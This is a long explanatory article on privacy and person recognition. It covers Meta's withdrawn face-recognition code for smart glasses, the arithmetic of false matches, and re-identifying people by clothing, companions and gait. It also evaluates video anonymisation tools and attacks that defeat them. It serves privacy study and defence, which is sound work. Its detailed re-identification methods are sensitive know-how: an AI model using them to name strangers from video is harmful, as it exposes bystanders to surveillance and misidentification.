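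### Meta's answers, and what has happened since

Meta first said it was only exploring the technology, according to Android Authority (2026). Andy Stone, a vice president at Meta, said the company couldn't explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, called the reporting "incredibly misleading". Stone was right in the sense that no user could switch the feature on, but his statement didn't answer the questions WIRED had sent before publication, such as whether Meta had already built the database of faces, how long the app would keep strangers' faces, and whether it would ever send them to Meta.

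The next version of the app came out on 5 June, one day after the report, without the face-recognition software, the notification or the folder for unrecognised faces. WIRED found only fragments left, such as a label in a debug menu and a dead link. In *VICTORY*, an EFF article, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) attribute the removal to the public reaction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that Meta denied the timing was related. A coincidence seems unlikely after five months in which Meta kept adding to the code, although companies do plan app updates in advance.

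Installing the update removed the software from a phone, along with the place where the app would have stored strangers' faces. Meta could still keep the code and add it again. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reports that Stone described the feature as purely exploratory. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta continues to deflect concerns about facial recognition features* that the company was still promising "a thoughtful approach" in mid-June.

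In July, Bosworth said in an interview that Meta was exploring several uses for face recognition, including one for people with impaired vision (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). A month earlier, Meta had refused to tell WIRED whether NameTag was for blind users. Accessibility may be a real aim, but it would be easier to believe if Meta let only blind users have the feature, or if the feature recognised only people who had agreed to it. By early December, Meta did not appear to have announced that it would release or drop the feature.

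On 29 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened a broader inquiry into the glasses. It concerns allegations that they capture sensitive images of wearers and bystanders without consent, and that Meta uses the images to train its AI, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. Mangalam (2026), in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*, gives 25 November as the deadline for a reply. Meta doesn't seem to have made one public. (Lawsuits over glasses and chatbots are a separate matter.)

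Bystanders can do little in the meantime. The glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, but Android Authority mentions reports that people have physically disabled it to film in secret. Even if the light worked, a passer-by couldn't tell from it whether the glasses were also trying to identify people.

### How many strangers would get a wrong name?

The choice between Meta's two reported versions matters for accuracy as well as privacy. Suppose the software wrongly accepts one in every million comparisons between two different people. This is an assumed figure for a good system, not a measured rate for NameTag. If a wearer passes *P* strangers and the gallery holds *N* faces, the expected number of false matches is

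$$E = P \times N \times f$$

where *f* is the error rate per comparison. Senator Merkley's office says that a wearer may pass hundreds or thousands of people in a day, so take 2,000 strangers, none of whom is in the gallery. With 1,000 faces on file, the result is 2,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2 false matches. With 10 million faces it is 20,000, or ten wrong names for each stranger.

A system that showed only the best match would give each stranger at most one wrong name. The last column of the table is therefore based on the chance that a stranger matches at least one face, 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

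| Faces in the gallery | Expected false matches | Strangers given a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | about 2 |
| 100,000 | 200 | about 190 |
| 1 million | 2,000 | about 1,260 |
| 10 million | 20,000 | nearly all 2,000 |

Suppose the wearer also passes ten friends whose faces are on file, and the glasses recognise nine of them. With 1,000 faces on file, nine of the about 11 names the glasses give are right, which is useful if the wearer treats each name as a suggestion. With 10 million, the glasses would give nearly 2,000 wrong names along with the nine right ones.

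A company with the larger gallery could raise the match threshold, but it would need an error rate of one in ten billion to get back to two false matches a day. A stricter threshold also rejects more correct matches, and it can reject nearly everyone when images are as poor as the worst ones used by Pangelinan and colleagues. Images taken in the street can be poor because people are often far away, moving or looking elsewhere. A system could instead compare faces only with those of people likely to be nearby, but it would need data on where those people were.

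The calculation treats every comparison as independent, but they aren't quite independent. Some people have a sibling or a lookalike in the gallery and would get the same wrong name every day, while others would rarely get one. The averages would still rise with the size of the gallery.

The code offers weak evidence that Meta was building the version limited to the wearer's own contacts. Each embedding takes up 8,192 bytes, so 1,000 of them need about 8 megabytes and 10 million need about 82 gigabytes, more than many phones could spare. A database on the phone would therefore suit a gallery of contacts, but Meta could compress the embeddings or move the search to its servers.

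### When the wrong name comes with a biography

A wrong name alone is often easy to correct. The wearer says "Hello, Ana", the stranger looks puzzled, and the wearer apologises. If the glasses also supply Ana's employer, home town and relationships, the wearer has more wrong information but less reason to question it. Some of the details will seem to fit by chance, as when a stranger wrongly matched to a nurse is near a hospital and seems to be on the way to work.

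The consequences depend on what is in the record. If it mentions a criminal conviction, a shop may refuse to serve the stranger, or a landlord may falsely claim that the flat is taken. The stranger can't correct the mistake if they don't know that someone searched for them. Ana is also harmed if the system wrongly records that she was in a bar or at a protest.

Comparing the stranger with Ana's profile photo may not help much. Larger galleries produce more convincing lookalikes, as they did in Argueta and colleagues' photo lineups, so errors would become more common and harder to catch by checking the photo.

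An assistant in smart glasses that reads the biography aloud might not catch wrong matches either, and could fluently describe the wrong person to the wearer. In Oh and colleagues' test, Gemini-3.6-Flash rarely declined to answer when the right person was missing.

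## Recognising people without seeing their faces

Meta's NameTag code had to find a face in a picture before it could do anything else with it. But when a person turns away from the camera, wears a mask or has their face blurred, the video still shows their clothes, build and way of walking, and often their friends, their surroundings and what they are doing. One of these cues rarely identifies anyone by itself, but a few together can if the searcher has a list of people to compare them with.

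### Three traits and a list of 20,000 people

Suppose the list covers 20,000 adults in one town, and a video shows a very tall person with red hair and a limp. If 5% of the people on the list are that tall, 4% have red hair and 2% limp, and the traits are independent of each other, the expected number of people with all three is

$$E = 20{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.04 \times 0.02 = 0.8$$

Height alone leaves 1,000 people, red hair reduces these to 40, and the limp leaves 0.8 on average.

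The search may still find the wrong person. If the person in the video is on the list, an average of 0.8 other people on it also fit, and there is about a 45% chance that nobody else does. If the person isn't on the list, there is still a 55% chance that someone on it fits, and a careless searcher would name them. The searcher also has to judge each trait correctly. With 90% accuracy on each, about 27% of searches would get at least one trait wrong and rule out the right person.

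Real traits are rarely independent. In general, the share of people with traits *A*, *B* and *C* is

$$P(A,B,C)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A,B)$$

where *P*(*B* | *A*) is the share of people with *A* who also have *B*. Suppose the traits are a very muscular build (5%), membership of a gym (4%) and competing in weightlifting (2%). If 40% of the muscular people belong to a gym and a quarter of those compete, the search leaves 100 people instead of 0.8. Traits that seldom go together have the opposite effect, so a weightlifter with a walking frame would be easier to find than the simple multiplication suggests.

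Biographical facts, such as the paramedic's employer in the earlier example, can narrow the list in the same way as physical traits. If the video also reveals an employer shared by 1% of the people on the list, the expected number of others who fit drops from 0.8 to 0.008. Biographical facts are often more useful than physical traits, because a trait helps only if it is both visible in the video and on record. Many records give a person's employer, town, age or sport, but few mention a limp or the colour of a coat.

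A person is easier to identify when there are fewer candidates. In a company with 200 employees, an average of 0.4 other people would match a description based on height and red hair alone.

How well people can be recognised without their faces depends on what information the searcher starts with. An employer with a blurred video of its own staff only has to choose among people it knows. The operator of several cameras may want to follow a pedestrian from one camera to the next without learning their name. Someone who finds a clip online must name the person without a list of candidates. Researchers have studied all three situations, but success in one is weak evidence about the others.

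### Blacked-out heads in photo albums

*Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) is an early study of recognising people within a known group. It used photos from Flickr albums in which about 600 people appeared some 13,000 times. The system received an average of ten tagged photos of each person, then had to identify the people in the untagged ones. It used features of the head, body and scene, and compared the untagged photos in each album with one another.

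The table shows how often it was right. The last column gives the score for always guessing the person who appears most often.

| Tagged and untagged photos come from | Heads visible | All heads blacked out | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same event | 86.4% | 71.3% | about 0.8% |
| Different days | 51.1% | 23.9% | about 2% |

Appearing on a different day protected people more than having their heads blacked out. The system recognised 71.3% of people with blacked-out heads at the same event, where they were presumably wearing the same clothes, but only 51.1% of people with visible heads on another day. Oh and colleagues conclude that making sure no tagged photo of them exists from the same event protects users better than blacking out their heads in all the photos.

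Hiding only one head is much less effective than hiding all of them. In a preliminary test with photos from different days, the system recognised about 15% of people from a photo with the head blacked out. This rose to 39% when it could also use other untagged photos from the same album. Clothing can connect a hidden face with a visible one, as it did for the actors seen from behind in iQIYI-VID.

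Blurring heads protected identity even less than blacking them out. The researchers chose a blur that resembled YouTube's and trained a model on blurred heads. Across different days, and without comparing untagged photos, the model recognised 28.8% of people with blurred heads, compared with 14.7% for blacked-out heads and 47.4% for visible ones.

These results come from 2016 networks, so a current system would probably do better. But the test was easier than a real search in one respect. Everyone the system had to recognise was among the 600 people with tagged photos, so the test included no strangers.

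### Companions and occasions

Two years later, Huang, Xiong and Lin (2018), in *Unifying Identification and Context Learning for Person Recognition*, used the same collection of albums to study context, meaning who else is present and what the occasion is. They didn't hide any faces. Their system compared four regions of each person (face, head, upper body and whole body) and decided for each photo how much each region should count:

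$$s(i,j)=\sum_r w_i^r\,w_j^r\,s^r(i,j)$$

Here *s*<sup>r</sup>(*i*, *j*) is the cosine similarity of region *r* in photos *i* and *j*, and the two weights *w* measure how useful that region is in each photo. Suppose the person faces the camera in one photo and has turned away in the other. The face might have weights of 0.9 and 0.05, and the whole body 0.5 and 0.8. The products are 0.045 for the face and 0.4 for the body, so the body's similarity counts about nine times as much as the face's.

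The system then sorted the photos into events with similar scenes and the same people. It started with names based on appearance and used them to work out the events and who tends to appear with whom. It then used that information to revise the names, and repeated the process about five times. For example, a blurred figure standing among Ana's closest friends in a hall where other photos show Ana is more likely to be Ana.

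Huang and colleagues also tested the system on frames from 192 films, with 1,218 main actors to recognise.

| Method | Albums, different days | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Each region always counts the same | 47.1% | 68.1% |
| Weights depend on the photo | 65.5% | 71.9% |
| Companions added | 65.9% | 72.6% |
| Companions and events added | 67.2% | 74.4% |

Most of the improvement in the albums came from choosing the right region to look at. Companions and events together added 1.7 percentage points in the albums and 2.5 in the films. These gains are modest, but the averages include many photos with a clear face, where context isn't needed. In one published example, the full system named the person correctly when every method based on appearance alone failed.

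Context can undermine privacy, because a person who hides their face can still be identified through friends who don't hide theirs. It can also cause errors, such as mistaking a cousin who comes to a family party for the first time for one of the usual guests.

Clothing also quickly stops being useful in films and television. Brown and colleagues used the same method to group characters, without naming them, by body and by face. Purity, which is high when each group contains only one character, averaged 58.5% for bodies alone and 82.5% when the method grouped faces first and used clothing only to add people seen from behind. They attribute the low score for bodies to costume changes.

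A system that identifies people only by their faces misses many of their appearances. In six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, Penny and Leonard are on screen together in 9% of frames, but both their faces are visible in only 3%.

### Pedestrians described in words

Clothing is most useful when little time passes between two recordings, as when a pedestrian walks past several cameras. Image models recognise people well in this situation by comparing whole pictures of them. Aufschläger, Shoeb and colleagues (2025) asked in *Following the Clues* whether a written description would be enough. They were concerned about street recordings that companies and researchers publish for work on self-driving cars, because blurring the faces still leaves details such as a red backpack, which anyone can describe and search for.

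Molmo-7B, a small open vision-language model, described each pedestrian as a graph, which is a set of items, such as a shirt or a backpack, with their attributes and the relations between them. One person's graph included a black backpack, a blue shirt and short black hair. A second network, trained on pedestrians with known identity numbers, turned each graph into an embedding. The system could then rank the pictures in a gallery by how closely their descriptions matched that of a new picture.

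The pictures came from six cameras outside a supermarket and two on a university campus in Hong Kong. Aufschläger and colleagues tested the system on about 700 people from each site who were not in the training data. The table gives rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the right person ranked first, for the descriptions and for a standard image model.

| Trained at | Tested at | Images | Descriptions only |
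|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | Supermarket | 94.3% | 31.8% |
| Campus | Campus | 61.6% | 11.5% |
| Supermarket | Campus | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| Campus | Supermarket | 54.8% | 25.9% |

A score of 31.8% is far better than chance with 750 people, but a poor substitute for the picture. This fits the calculation with three traits, since many people outside a supermarket will have both a black backpack and a blue shirt. The right person was among the top five results in 53.6% of searches, which could still help someone willing to look through them.

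On the campus, the descriptions worked about as well after training at the supermarket as after training on the campus itself, whereas the image model's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 9.9%. A description such as "backpack" still applies when the camera and the background change. But this was the only one of the four comparisons in which the descriptions did better, and the margin was 2.5 points. At the supermarket, adding descriptions to another image model reduced its accuracy from 93.0% to 82.7%.

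Aufschläger and colleagues also wanted to find out which details made people identifiable, so that publishers could hide those and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Their measure didn't help, because it gave every detail nearly the same score. They warn that the approach may not work when people change clothes, and it was too slow for live video. A better vision-language model would probably write more distinctive descriptions, but it couldn't distinguish two people in the same school uniform if there were no visible differences between them.

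The system in the experiment found other pictures of the same person but did not name anyone. A searcher would need to get the name from somewhere else, such as a payment at the supermarket till.

### Recognising a walk

Gait recognition tries to identify people by their build and way of walking, which stay roughly the same from day to day even when their clothes change. It works at a distance and at low resolution, and it doesn't need the person's cooperation.

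Most systems first reduce each frame to a silhouette, a white outline on a black background. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added more information about movement. It estimated the positions of 17 points on the body, such as the elbows and knees, and drew a skeleton from them inside the silhouette, combining three frames at a time to capture motion. It also fitted a three-dimensional model of the body to the person's pose. A network then turned all this into one embedding for the walk.

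The system's rank-1 accuracy was 81.6% on Gait3D, a dataset from 39 cameras in a supermarket, with 1,000 people set aside for testing. Putting the new silhouettes and body-part maps into another team's network raised this to 85.6%. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 80.8% on GREW, a larger dataset with 882 cameras and 6,000 people in the test set.

Each of these scores comes from a system trained and tested on the same dataset, though with different people. An operator who installs such a system at a new site may not have training data from there. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested their system on datasets it hadn't been trained on, including SUSTech1K, which was recorded outdoors, and CCPG, which covers 200 people who changed their clothes.

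| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gait3D | 81.6% | 26.3% (SUSTech1K), 28.8% (CCPG) |
| SUSTech1K | 85.6% | 47.3% (Gait3D), 31.4% (CCPG) |

The same system can recognise four in five people in one supermarket when trained on data from there, but about one in four when trained on data from somewhere else. A buyer who doesn't collect new data would probably get results closer to the lower figure.

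Clothing also affects accuracy, even though a silhouette contains no colours. When Lin and colleagues trained on Gait3D and tested on CCPG, accuracy was 83.8% for people who had changed only their bag and 15.0% for those who had changed all their clothes. A coat or skirt alters the outline, which the system had evidently relied on. Training on people who change clothes helps a great deal. The system in *Learning A Unified Template*, trained on CCPG, scored 93.6% with a different bag and 84.3% with all different clothes. On SUSTech1K, it recognised 91.4% of people in normal conditions but only 29.6% at night, presumably because software can't extract a clean outline in the dark.

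*MHRGait* (2026) describes a system that recognises people from their estimated body pose instead of their silhouettes. It averaged 68.2% on CCPG, up from 60.4% for the best earlier pose-based system, whereas silhouettes gave 88.6% in *Learning A Unified Template*. This suggests that many people can be identified by their movement, and that gait recognition from silhouettes also depends on build and on the shape of clothes and hair. The comparison is rough, because the systems differ in other ways and errors in estimating pose also lower the pose-based score.

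Lin and colleagues write that silhouettes have privacy advantages over ordinary colour video. This is true in the sense that a silhouette doesn't show a face, skin colour or a logo on a shirt. It is a strange claim to make for a system whose purpose is to identify people from their silhouettes. (Hiding the body and gait as well takes different methods.)

Like the pedestrian descriptions, gait recognition needs another source for the person's name, and few organisations have a gallery of videos of named people walking. But an employer could easily build one by filming staff as they walk up to a door and use their entry cards, which identify them.

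### Naming someone without a list

*Beyond Closed-Pool Video Retrieval* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) includes an example in which a model named a person from a description alone. The paper addresses a harmless problem, finding an online video that someone only half remembers. The team took videos from YouTube and had Gemini 3 Pro write vague memories of them, telling it to leave out most names. Ten researchers checked the results. An AI agent then read each memory, reasoned about where the video might have come from, wrote two search queries and looked at the top two results for each.

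One memory was of a workout video in which a muscular man with a full beard, a tight grey T-shirt and dark blue shorts used a leg-press machine. It also included the cool colours, on-screen text, electronic music and a young man's fast, professional narration. The agent considered two well-known fitness YouTubers, chose the one who best fitted the build, beard, teaching style and colours, and searched for his name. A human checker agreed that the search had found a matching video.

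The agent had only the text when it named the man, so blurring his face in the video would have made no difference. It did not use a gallery either. The link between his appearance and his name was in the model's parameters, presumably learned from the many web pages about him and his videos.

That is also why the example is weak evidence about private people. A successful YouTuber has a recognisable style, which fans and journalists describe in text that ends up in training data, and his videos are easy to find by name. Much of the description was about the production rather than the man, and a passer-by has no production style. With a private person, the model would have nothing to connect the beard and build to.

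It is also a single case, which Yu and colleagues published to illustrate a checking error. The agent's search found the right video, but the model that checked the results wrongly rejected it. Their other examples include several bad guesses about the source. The agent attributed a video of farm and wild animals to a Google DeepMind demonstration of AI-generated sound, and it suspected that a melancholy music video was by the singer Jay Chou. Neither search found the right video. In another case, the remembered video showed a man with metal-rimmed glasses and an orange-red shirt lecturing on ancient Chinese poetry. The agent considered two presenters, decided that neither fitted well enough, and searched for the shirt and the subject instead, which also failed.

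Yu and colleagues chose these cases to show different kinds of error, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such guesses are right. The overall results are more informative, but they measure how often the agent found the right video, not how often it identified the right person. The agent can find a video without knowing who is in it, or miss the video despite naming the right person. With Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, the agent found the exact link for 20.6% of the memories, compared with 54.2% for humans. When the memory covered the whole video and copies of it also counted, the agent scored 57.0% and humans 72.8%.

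A proper test would use consenting people with little about them online. It would hide their faces, give an agent the video and web access, and count wrong names as well as right ones. Results are hardest to predict for people who are not famous but have left some traces on the web. An agent that can't recognise a receptionist might still read the hotel's name on her jacket, find the staff page and compare her height and hair with those of the dozen people on it. A few ordinary traits can be enough to identify someone from such a short list.

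## Anonymising the whole body in video

People's clothes, build and gait can identify them even when they hide their faces, so a publisher who wants to protect the people in a video may have to change more than faces. Masking particular identifiers, such as faces or number plates, is de-identification. Anonymisation is more demanding. It means altering the video so that nobody could recognise the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Many papers and tools use the word "anonymisation" for both. (Whether an altered video counts as anonymous in law is a separate question.)

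### Blurring faces

Face-blurring software detects each face and draws a box around it. It usually enlarges the box a little, then applies Gaussian blur, which replaces every pixel inside the box with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) describes this for pictures from Indian traffic cameras, with boxes enlarged by 20%. The team also blurred number plates and the camera names and times printed on the frames. Hackathon participants had already labelled the original pictures, so the blurring protected passers-by only from later users of the dataset.

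Blurring faces reduces a model's accuracy only slightly when its task doesn't depend on them. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) tested this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to train and compare image models. Only three of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people, but 17% of its 1.4 million pictures show a face, because people also appear in pictures of other things, such as chairs and dogs. When they trained and tested models on pictures with blurred faces, the share of pictures with the right label among a model's top five guesses fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points.

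Finding the faces was harder. Yang and colleagues used Amazon's face detector and paid crowd workers to correct its results. In 1,000 pictures from categories chosen for their difficulty, the detector missed 43 faces, and 19 were still missed after the workers' corrections.

In *AViD Dataset*, Piergiovanni and Ryoo (2020) collected 450,000 video clips of 887 actions and blurred every face their detector found. An action-recognition model was right 47.9% of the time with blurred faces and 48.2% with visible ones. But they had already removed actions such as smiling and putting on eyeliner, so the comparison leaves out those for which blurring would reduce accuracy most. They write that blurring "prevents humans and machines from identifying people in the videos", which is too strong. Yang and colleagues warn that height and clothing may still identify people.

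EgoBlur, a current tool that Meta developed for recordings from its research glasses, blurs faces and number plates. Its detector gives each possible face or plate a confidence score, and by default the tool blurs only those above 0.9. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) reports that this setting misses many faces and plates, so the researchers also tested EgoBlur at 0.5. Catching more faces usually means blurring more things that aren't faces. The researchers' own tool ignores faces smaller than 8 pixels. When they removed that limit, it caught a few more faces but produced about five times as many false alarms.

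### Generating a different person

The simplest way to hide a body is to black it out, but this also hides what the person is doing. Generative replacement tries to keep the action by putting a different person in the same place. Most systems work roughly like this:

1. A model marks the pixels that belong to each person in every frame. These pixels form a mask.
2. Other models record what should stay the same, such as the positions of the person's joints, the distance of objects from the camera and a written description of the scene.
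3. The software removes the person's pixels, or most of the detail in them.
4. A diffusion model, which has learned to turn random noise into realistic pictures, fills the gap with a new person in the same pose.
5. The system keeps the new person's appearance steady from frame to frame.

DeepPrivacy2, a 2023 tool, skips the last step and processes each frame separately, so the new person's appearance can change from one frame to the next. Three papers from 2026 propose fixes.

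*ReGenHuman* (Sun, Barkataki and colleagues, 2026) paints the person grey, draws a stick figure of the pose on top and gives the result to a video generator. One version keeps the original background. Another replaces it with a map of distances from the camera, which also removes street signs and other writing. Sun and colleagues say their design guarantees that none of the original person's pixels can reach the new video. This is true only if the grey mask covers everyone. If the software misses a bystander, the version with the original background leaves that person unchanged. The written description given to the generator can also carry information about someone's looks. In one example, changing "a young woman" to "an elderly woman" changed the person in the video to match.

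Sun and colleagues tested the method by altering 500 recordings of people and having a recogniser search for each person among unaltered recordings. In a separate test, they had a vision-language model answer questions about what people were doing in other altered videos.

| Treatment | Right person found, standard test | Right person found after a change of clothes | Questions answered correctly |
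|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | not reported | 86.4% |
| Face blurred (EgoBlur) | 100.0% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Body pixelated | 100.0% | 84.8% | 78.2% |
| Body blurred | 50.0% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| Body blacked out | 7.6% | 17.4% | 73.5% |
| New body (DeepPrivacy2) | 7.0% | 29.0% | 73.1% |
| New body (ReGenHuman, original background) | 3.2% | 1.4% | 82.4% |

EgoBlur left the body visible and did almost nothing to stop the recogniser. Pixelating the whole body did little better and reduced accuracy on the questions far more. ReGenHuman was the hardest to match in both tests and lost only 4 points on the questions. However, it takes about two minutes to process a five-second clip on one graphics processor, so an hour of video would take about a day.

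*StablePrivacy* (Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep more of the original video. The system adds a lot of random noise to one copy of each frame and a little to another. It generates the new person from the noisier copy and takes structure from the cleaner one, which makes the altered video more useful for training. It also preserves some of the type and colour of the clothing.

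Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that this identifies someone only if nobody else in the group wears anything similar. Their argument is fair for a dataset of thousands of pedestrians but weaker for an office of 20 people.

The usefulness of the altered videos was measured by training a model on them and testing it on real ones. The model recognised 77.5% of actions, compared with 81.3% after training on the originals. Some of this success came from the scenery, since a model can guess golf from a green course. With the background removed, the scores fell to 58.0% and 64.1% respectively.

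### Choosing a new identity

*Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a system that uses the same video generator as ReGenHuman but chooses the new person's identity in advance. MOSAIC first marks everything that looks like a person. A vision-language model then sorts these shapes into real people, people in paintings, shadows and uncertain cases. MOSAIC replaces the real people and the uncertain cases, because missing a person is worse than altering a bit of background.

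Next, a model describes the person's gender, age group, build, skin tone and clothing, and fixed rules change each of them. A slim young woman in a red dress might become a muscular elderly man in a denim jacket. MOSAIC fills the person's outline with grey and prompts the generator to produce the new identity. The output doesn't always match that identity, partly because the outline still has the original person's shape.

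### Five kinds of attacker

Chen and colleagues tested the result with recognisers that rely on different cues:

- A clothing-based recogniser compares people's general appearance.
- A clothing-independent recogniser has learned to ignore clothes and use build, hair and face.
- A face recogniser compares faces.
- A gait recogniser compares moving silhouettes.
- A vision-language model labels attributes, namely gender, age group, hair and the colours of the clothes.

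The main test used 50 clips from OpenHumanVid, a collection of videos of people, and treated each clip as a separate person. The first four attackers started with a picture or silhouette from an original clip and had to find the altered version of that clip among all 50. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

An attacker that compares two versions of the same frame may succeed because the pose, camera angle and background match. Chen and colleagues therefore took the original pictures from the first 40% of each clip and the altered pictures from the last 40%. For gait, they compared the first half with the second. In a second set of clips, filmed in a museum, the gait recogniser matched 89.8% of MOSAIC's clips when both versions came from the same moments and 14.6% when they came from different moments.

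The table gives the results for OpenHumanVid at different moments. The last column is the share of attribute labels that stayed the same. For MOSAIC, about 45% would stay the same by chance.

| Treatment | Clothing-based | Clothing-independent | Face | Gait | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 96.2% | 98.4% | 83.0% | – |
| New face only (DeepPrivacy2) | 97.5% | 95.2% | 22.4% | 76.6% | 84.6% |
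| Body blurred | 78.7% | 85.1% | 68.2% | 61.7% | 48.8% |
| ReGenHuman | 63.8% | 80.8% | 26.3% | 70.2% | 79.2% |
| New body (DeepPrivacy2) | 33.1% | 30.1% | 4.9% | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| MOSAIC | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% | 50.0% |
| Body greyed out | 6.1% | 8.9% | 4.1% | 21.3% | 15.0% |

MOSAIC gave the best protection of the methods that leave a realistic person in the video. It brought face recognition close to chance, but the clothing-based recogniser still found the right clip about 12 times as often as guessing would. With only 50 clips, the recogniser's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 35%. Some of its matches may come from the background rather than the person, because a picture cut out around someone includes some background, which MOSAIC deliberately preserves.

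The test exaggerates the protection from greying people out, which looks safest in the table. The software that cuts out people for the clothing-based recogniser found them in only eight of the greyed-out clips, and the test counted the rest as failed recognitions, although a human attacker could still look at the grey shape.

On the museum clips, MOSAIC reduced the clothing-based score from 29.4% to 12.2% and the face score from 26.2% to 17.0%. These drops are weaker evidence, because the attackers did badly even on the unaltered clips.

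### Two very different scores for ReGenHuman

The clothing-independent recogniser matched 80.8% of ReGenHuman's clips in this test, while Sun and colleagues reported 1.4% for people who had changed clothes. The two teams used different videos and galleries, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but such a large gap needs an explanation.

The written description is one likely cause. After ReGenHuman processed the clips, the hair label stayed the same in 81.2% of them (37.1% expected by chance) and the colour of the upper clothing in 70.8% (30.0% expected by chance). The generator never received the pixels inside the mask, so it probably got these details from the description.

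When Chen and colleagues put the original person's attributes in MOSAIC's prompt instead of new ones, the clothing-independent recogniser's score on the museum clips rose from 16.4% to 24.4%. A system that deletes someone's picture can therefore still restore some of their appearance from a written description.

Each team also got better results for its own method than for its competitors', so a publisher would be wise to test any of these tools on its own footage.

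### Why the gait stays

ReGenHuman and StablePrivacy give the generator the original joint positions in every frame, and MOSAIC gives it the original outline. The generated person therefore takes the same steps at the same moments, often with limbs of the same proportions, which preserves much of the information a gait recogniser uses.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the treatments that best preserved pose also tended to leave gait easiest to recognise. In the table, a pose similarity of 1 means the joints are in exactly the same places, and the last column shows the share of clips in which an action classifier's top choice stayed the same.

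| Treatment | Pose similarity | Gait recognised | Same top action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New face only (DeepPrivacy2) | 0.91 | 76.6% | 40% |
| New body (DeepPrivacy2) | 0.88 | 74.5% | 8% |
| ReGenHuman | 0.88 | 70.2% | 26% |
| Body blurred | 0.63 | 61.7% | 14% |
| MOSAIC | 0.54 | 42.6% | 12% |
| Body greyed out | 0.29 | 21.3% | 12% |

MOSAIC's lower gait score therefore seems to come at least partly from changing the movement, which it was meant to preserve. The classifier's top choice stayed the same in only 12% of clips, no more than when the software greyed people out. This probably makes MOSAIC look worse than it is, because even replacing just the face changed the top choice in 60% of clips, so the classifier must be unreliable on this footage. On a less strict measure, which compares the classifier's scores for all its categories, similarity to the original was 60.7% for MOSAIC, 77.6%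 for ReGenHuman and 44.8% for greyed-out people. Even so, it is hard to say that MOSAIC preserved the action well.

StablePrivacy has the same problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a gait recogniser on a dataset of pedestrians, and it found the right person in 24.7% of searches with the original video and 13.0% with the altered video. The alteration cut the recogniser's success rate by about half, but it could still identify some people by their walk.

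*Privacy Beyond the Face*, a study of cameras that monitor factory work, notes that most anonymisation still covers only the face. *GaitProtector* (2026) is meant to disguise the gait itself by making it resemble someone else's. This could work well for a dataset of people cooking or playing golf, where their exact way of walking doesn't matter, but it would make a video useless to a doctor studying a patient's limp.

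### Attackers who train on altered video

All the recognisers in these tests had learned from ordinary video. A determined attacker could do better by running the anonymisation software on their own videos of people they know. With enough pairs of original and altered videos, the attacker could train a recogniser to use whatever identifying cues the software leaves in the video.

Suppose the software always turns red coats green. A recogniser trained only on clear video will fail to match the green coat to the red one, but a recogniser trained on pairs of clear and anonymised video can learn the change. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2023) criticises tests that use the first kind, because even a simple rearrangement of the data can defeat it, and recommends training the recogniser on anonymised data. *SEBA* (2024), a framework for such tests, assumes that the attacker knows the publisher's method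 and settings and has other data to train on.

This kind of training has already worked against simple blurring. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), networks trained on blurred faces picked the right person out of 40 more than half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues state that they exclude this attacker from their tests. The exclusion matters because their code is public and anyone can use it to make pairs. Chen and colleagues also used only ready-made recognisers and leave attackers that adapt to MOSAIC for future work. The scores in both papers are therefore better read as the minimum an attacker could achieve.

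MOSAIC's rules show what such an attacker might learn. It picks the new clothes at random from a fixed list, so they reveal nothing about the old ones, but it always specifies the opposite gender. In the OpenHumanVid clips, the gender label matched the original 35.4% of the time, compared with 44.3% expected by chance. An attacker who knew the rule might therefore do slightly better by guessing the opposite of the gender shown in the video. The sample is small, so this difference could be due to chance, and gender alone would identify nobody, but a trained recogniser could combine many such clues.

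Even the choice between two ready-made recognisers can change how well blurring appears to work. Chen and colleagues first used one trained on general pictures, which matched 36.8% of the blurred people in OpenHumanVid. A version trained to recognise pedestrians matched 78.7%, so the first test alone would have made blurring seem much more effective than it is.

### How much usefulness does privacy cost?

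*PrivHAR-Bench* (Ansari, 2026) compares several strengths of protection on the same videos. It has 1,932 clips of 15 activities, such as jumping jacks, tai chi and mopping a floor. Ansari altered the area inside a box around the main person in each clip in several ways, then trained and tested a model on each version. Guessing the activity at random would be right 6.7% of the time.

One version blurs the person. Another leaves only white edges on a black background. The rest cut the box into small squares and shuffle them differently in every frame, using a secret key. To rank the versions, Ansari combines accuracy with the similarity between the altered and original pictures, where 1 means identical:

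$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{accuracy on altered video}}{\text{accuracy on clear video}}\times(1-\text{similarity})$$

For the edge version, this gives 66.2 ÷ 88.8 × (1 − 0.043) = 0.71.

| Version | Activities recognised | Similarity to original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88.8% | 1.00 | – |
| Blurred | 66.5% | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Edges only | 66.2% | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Shuffled, 16-pixel squares | 66.2% | 0.68 | 0.24 |
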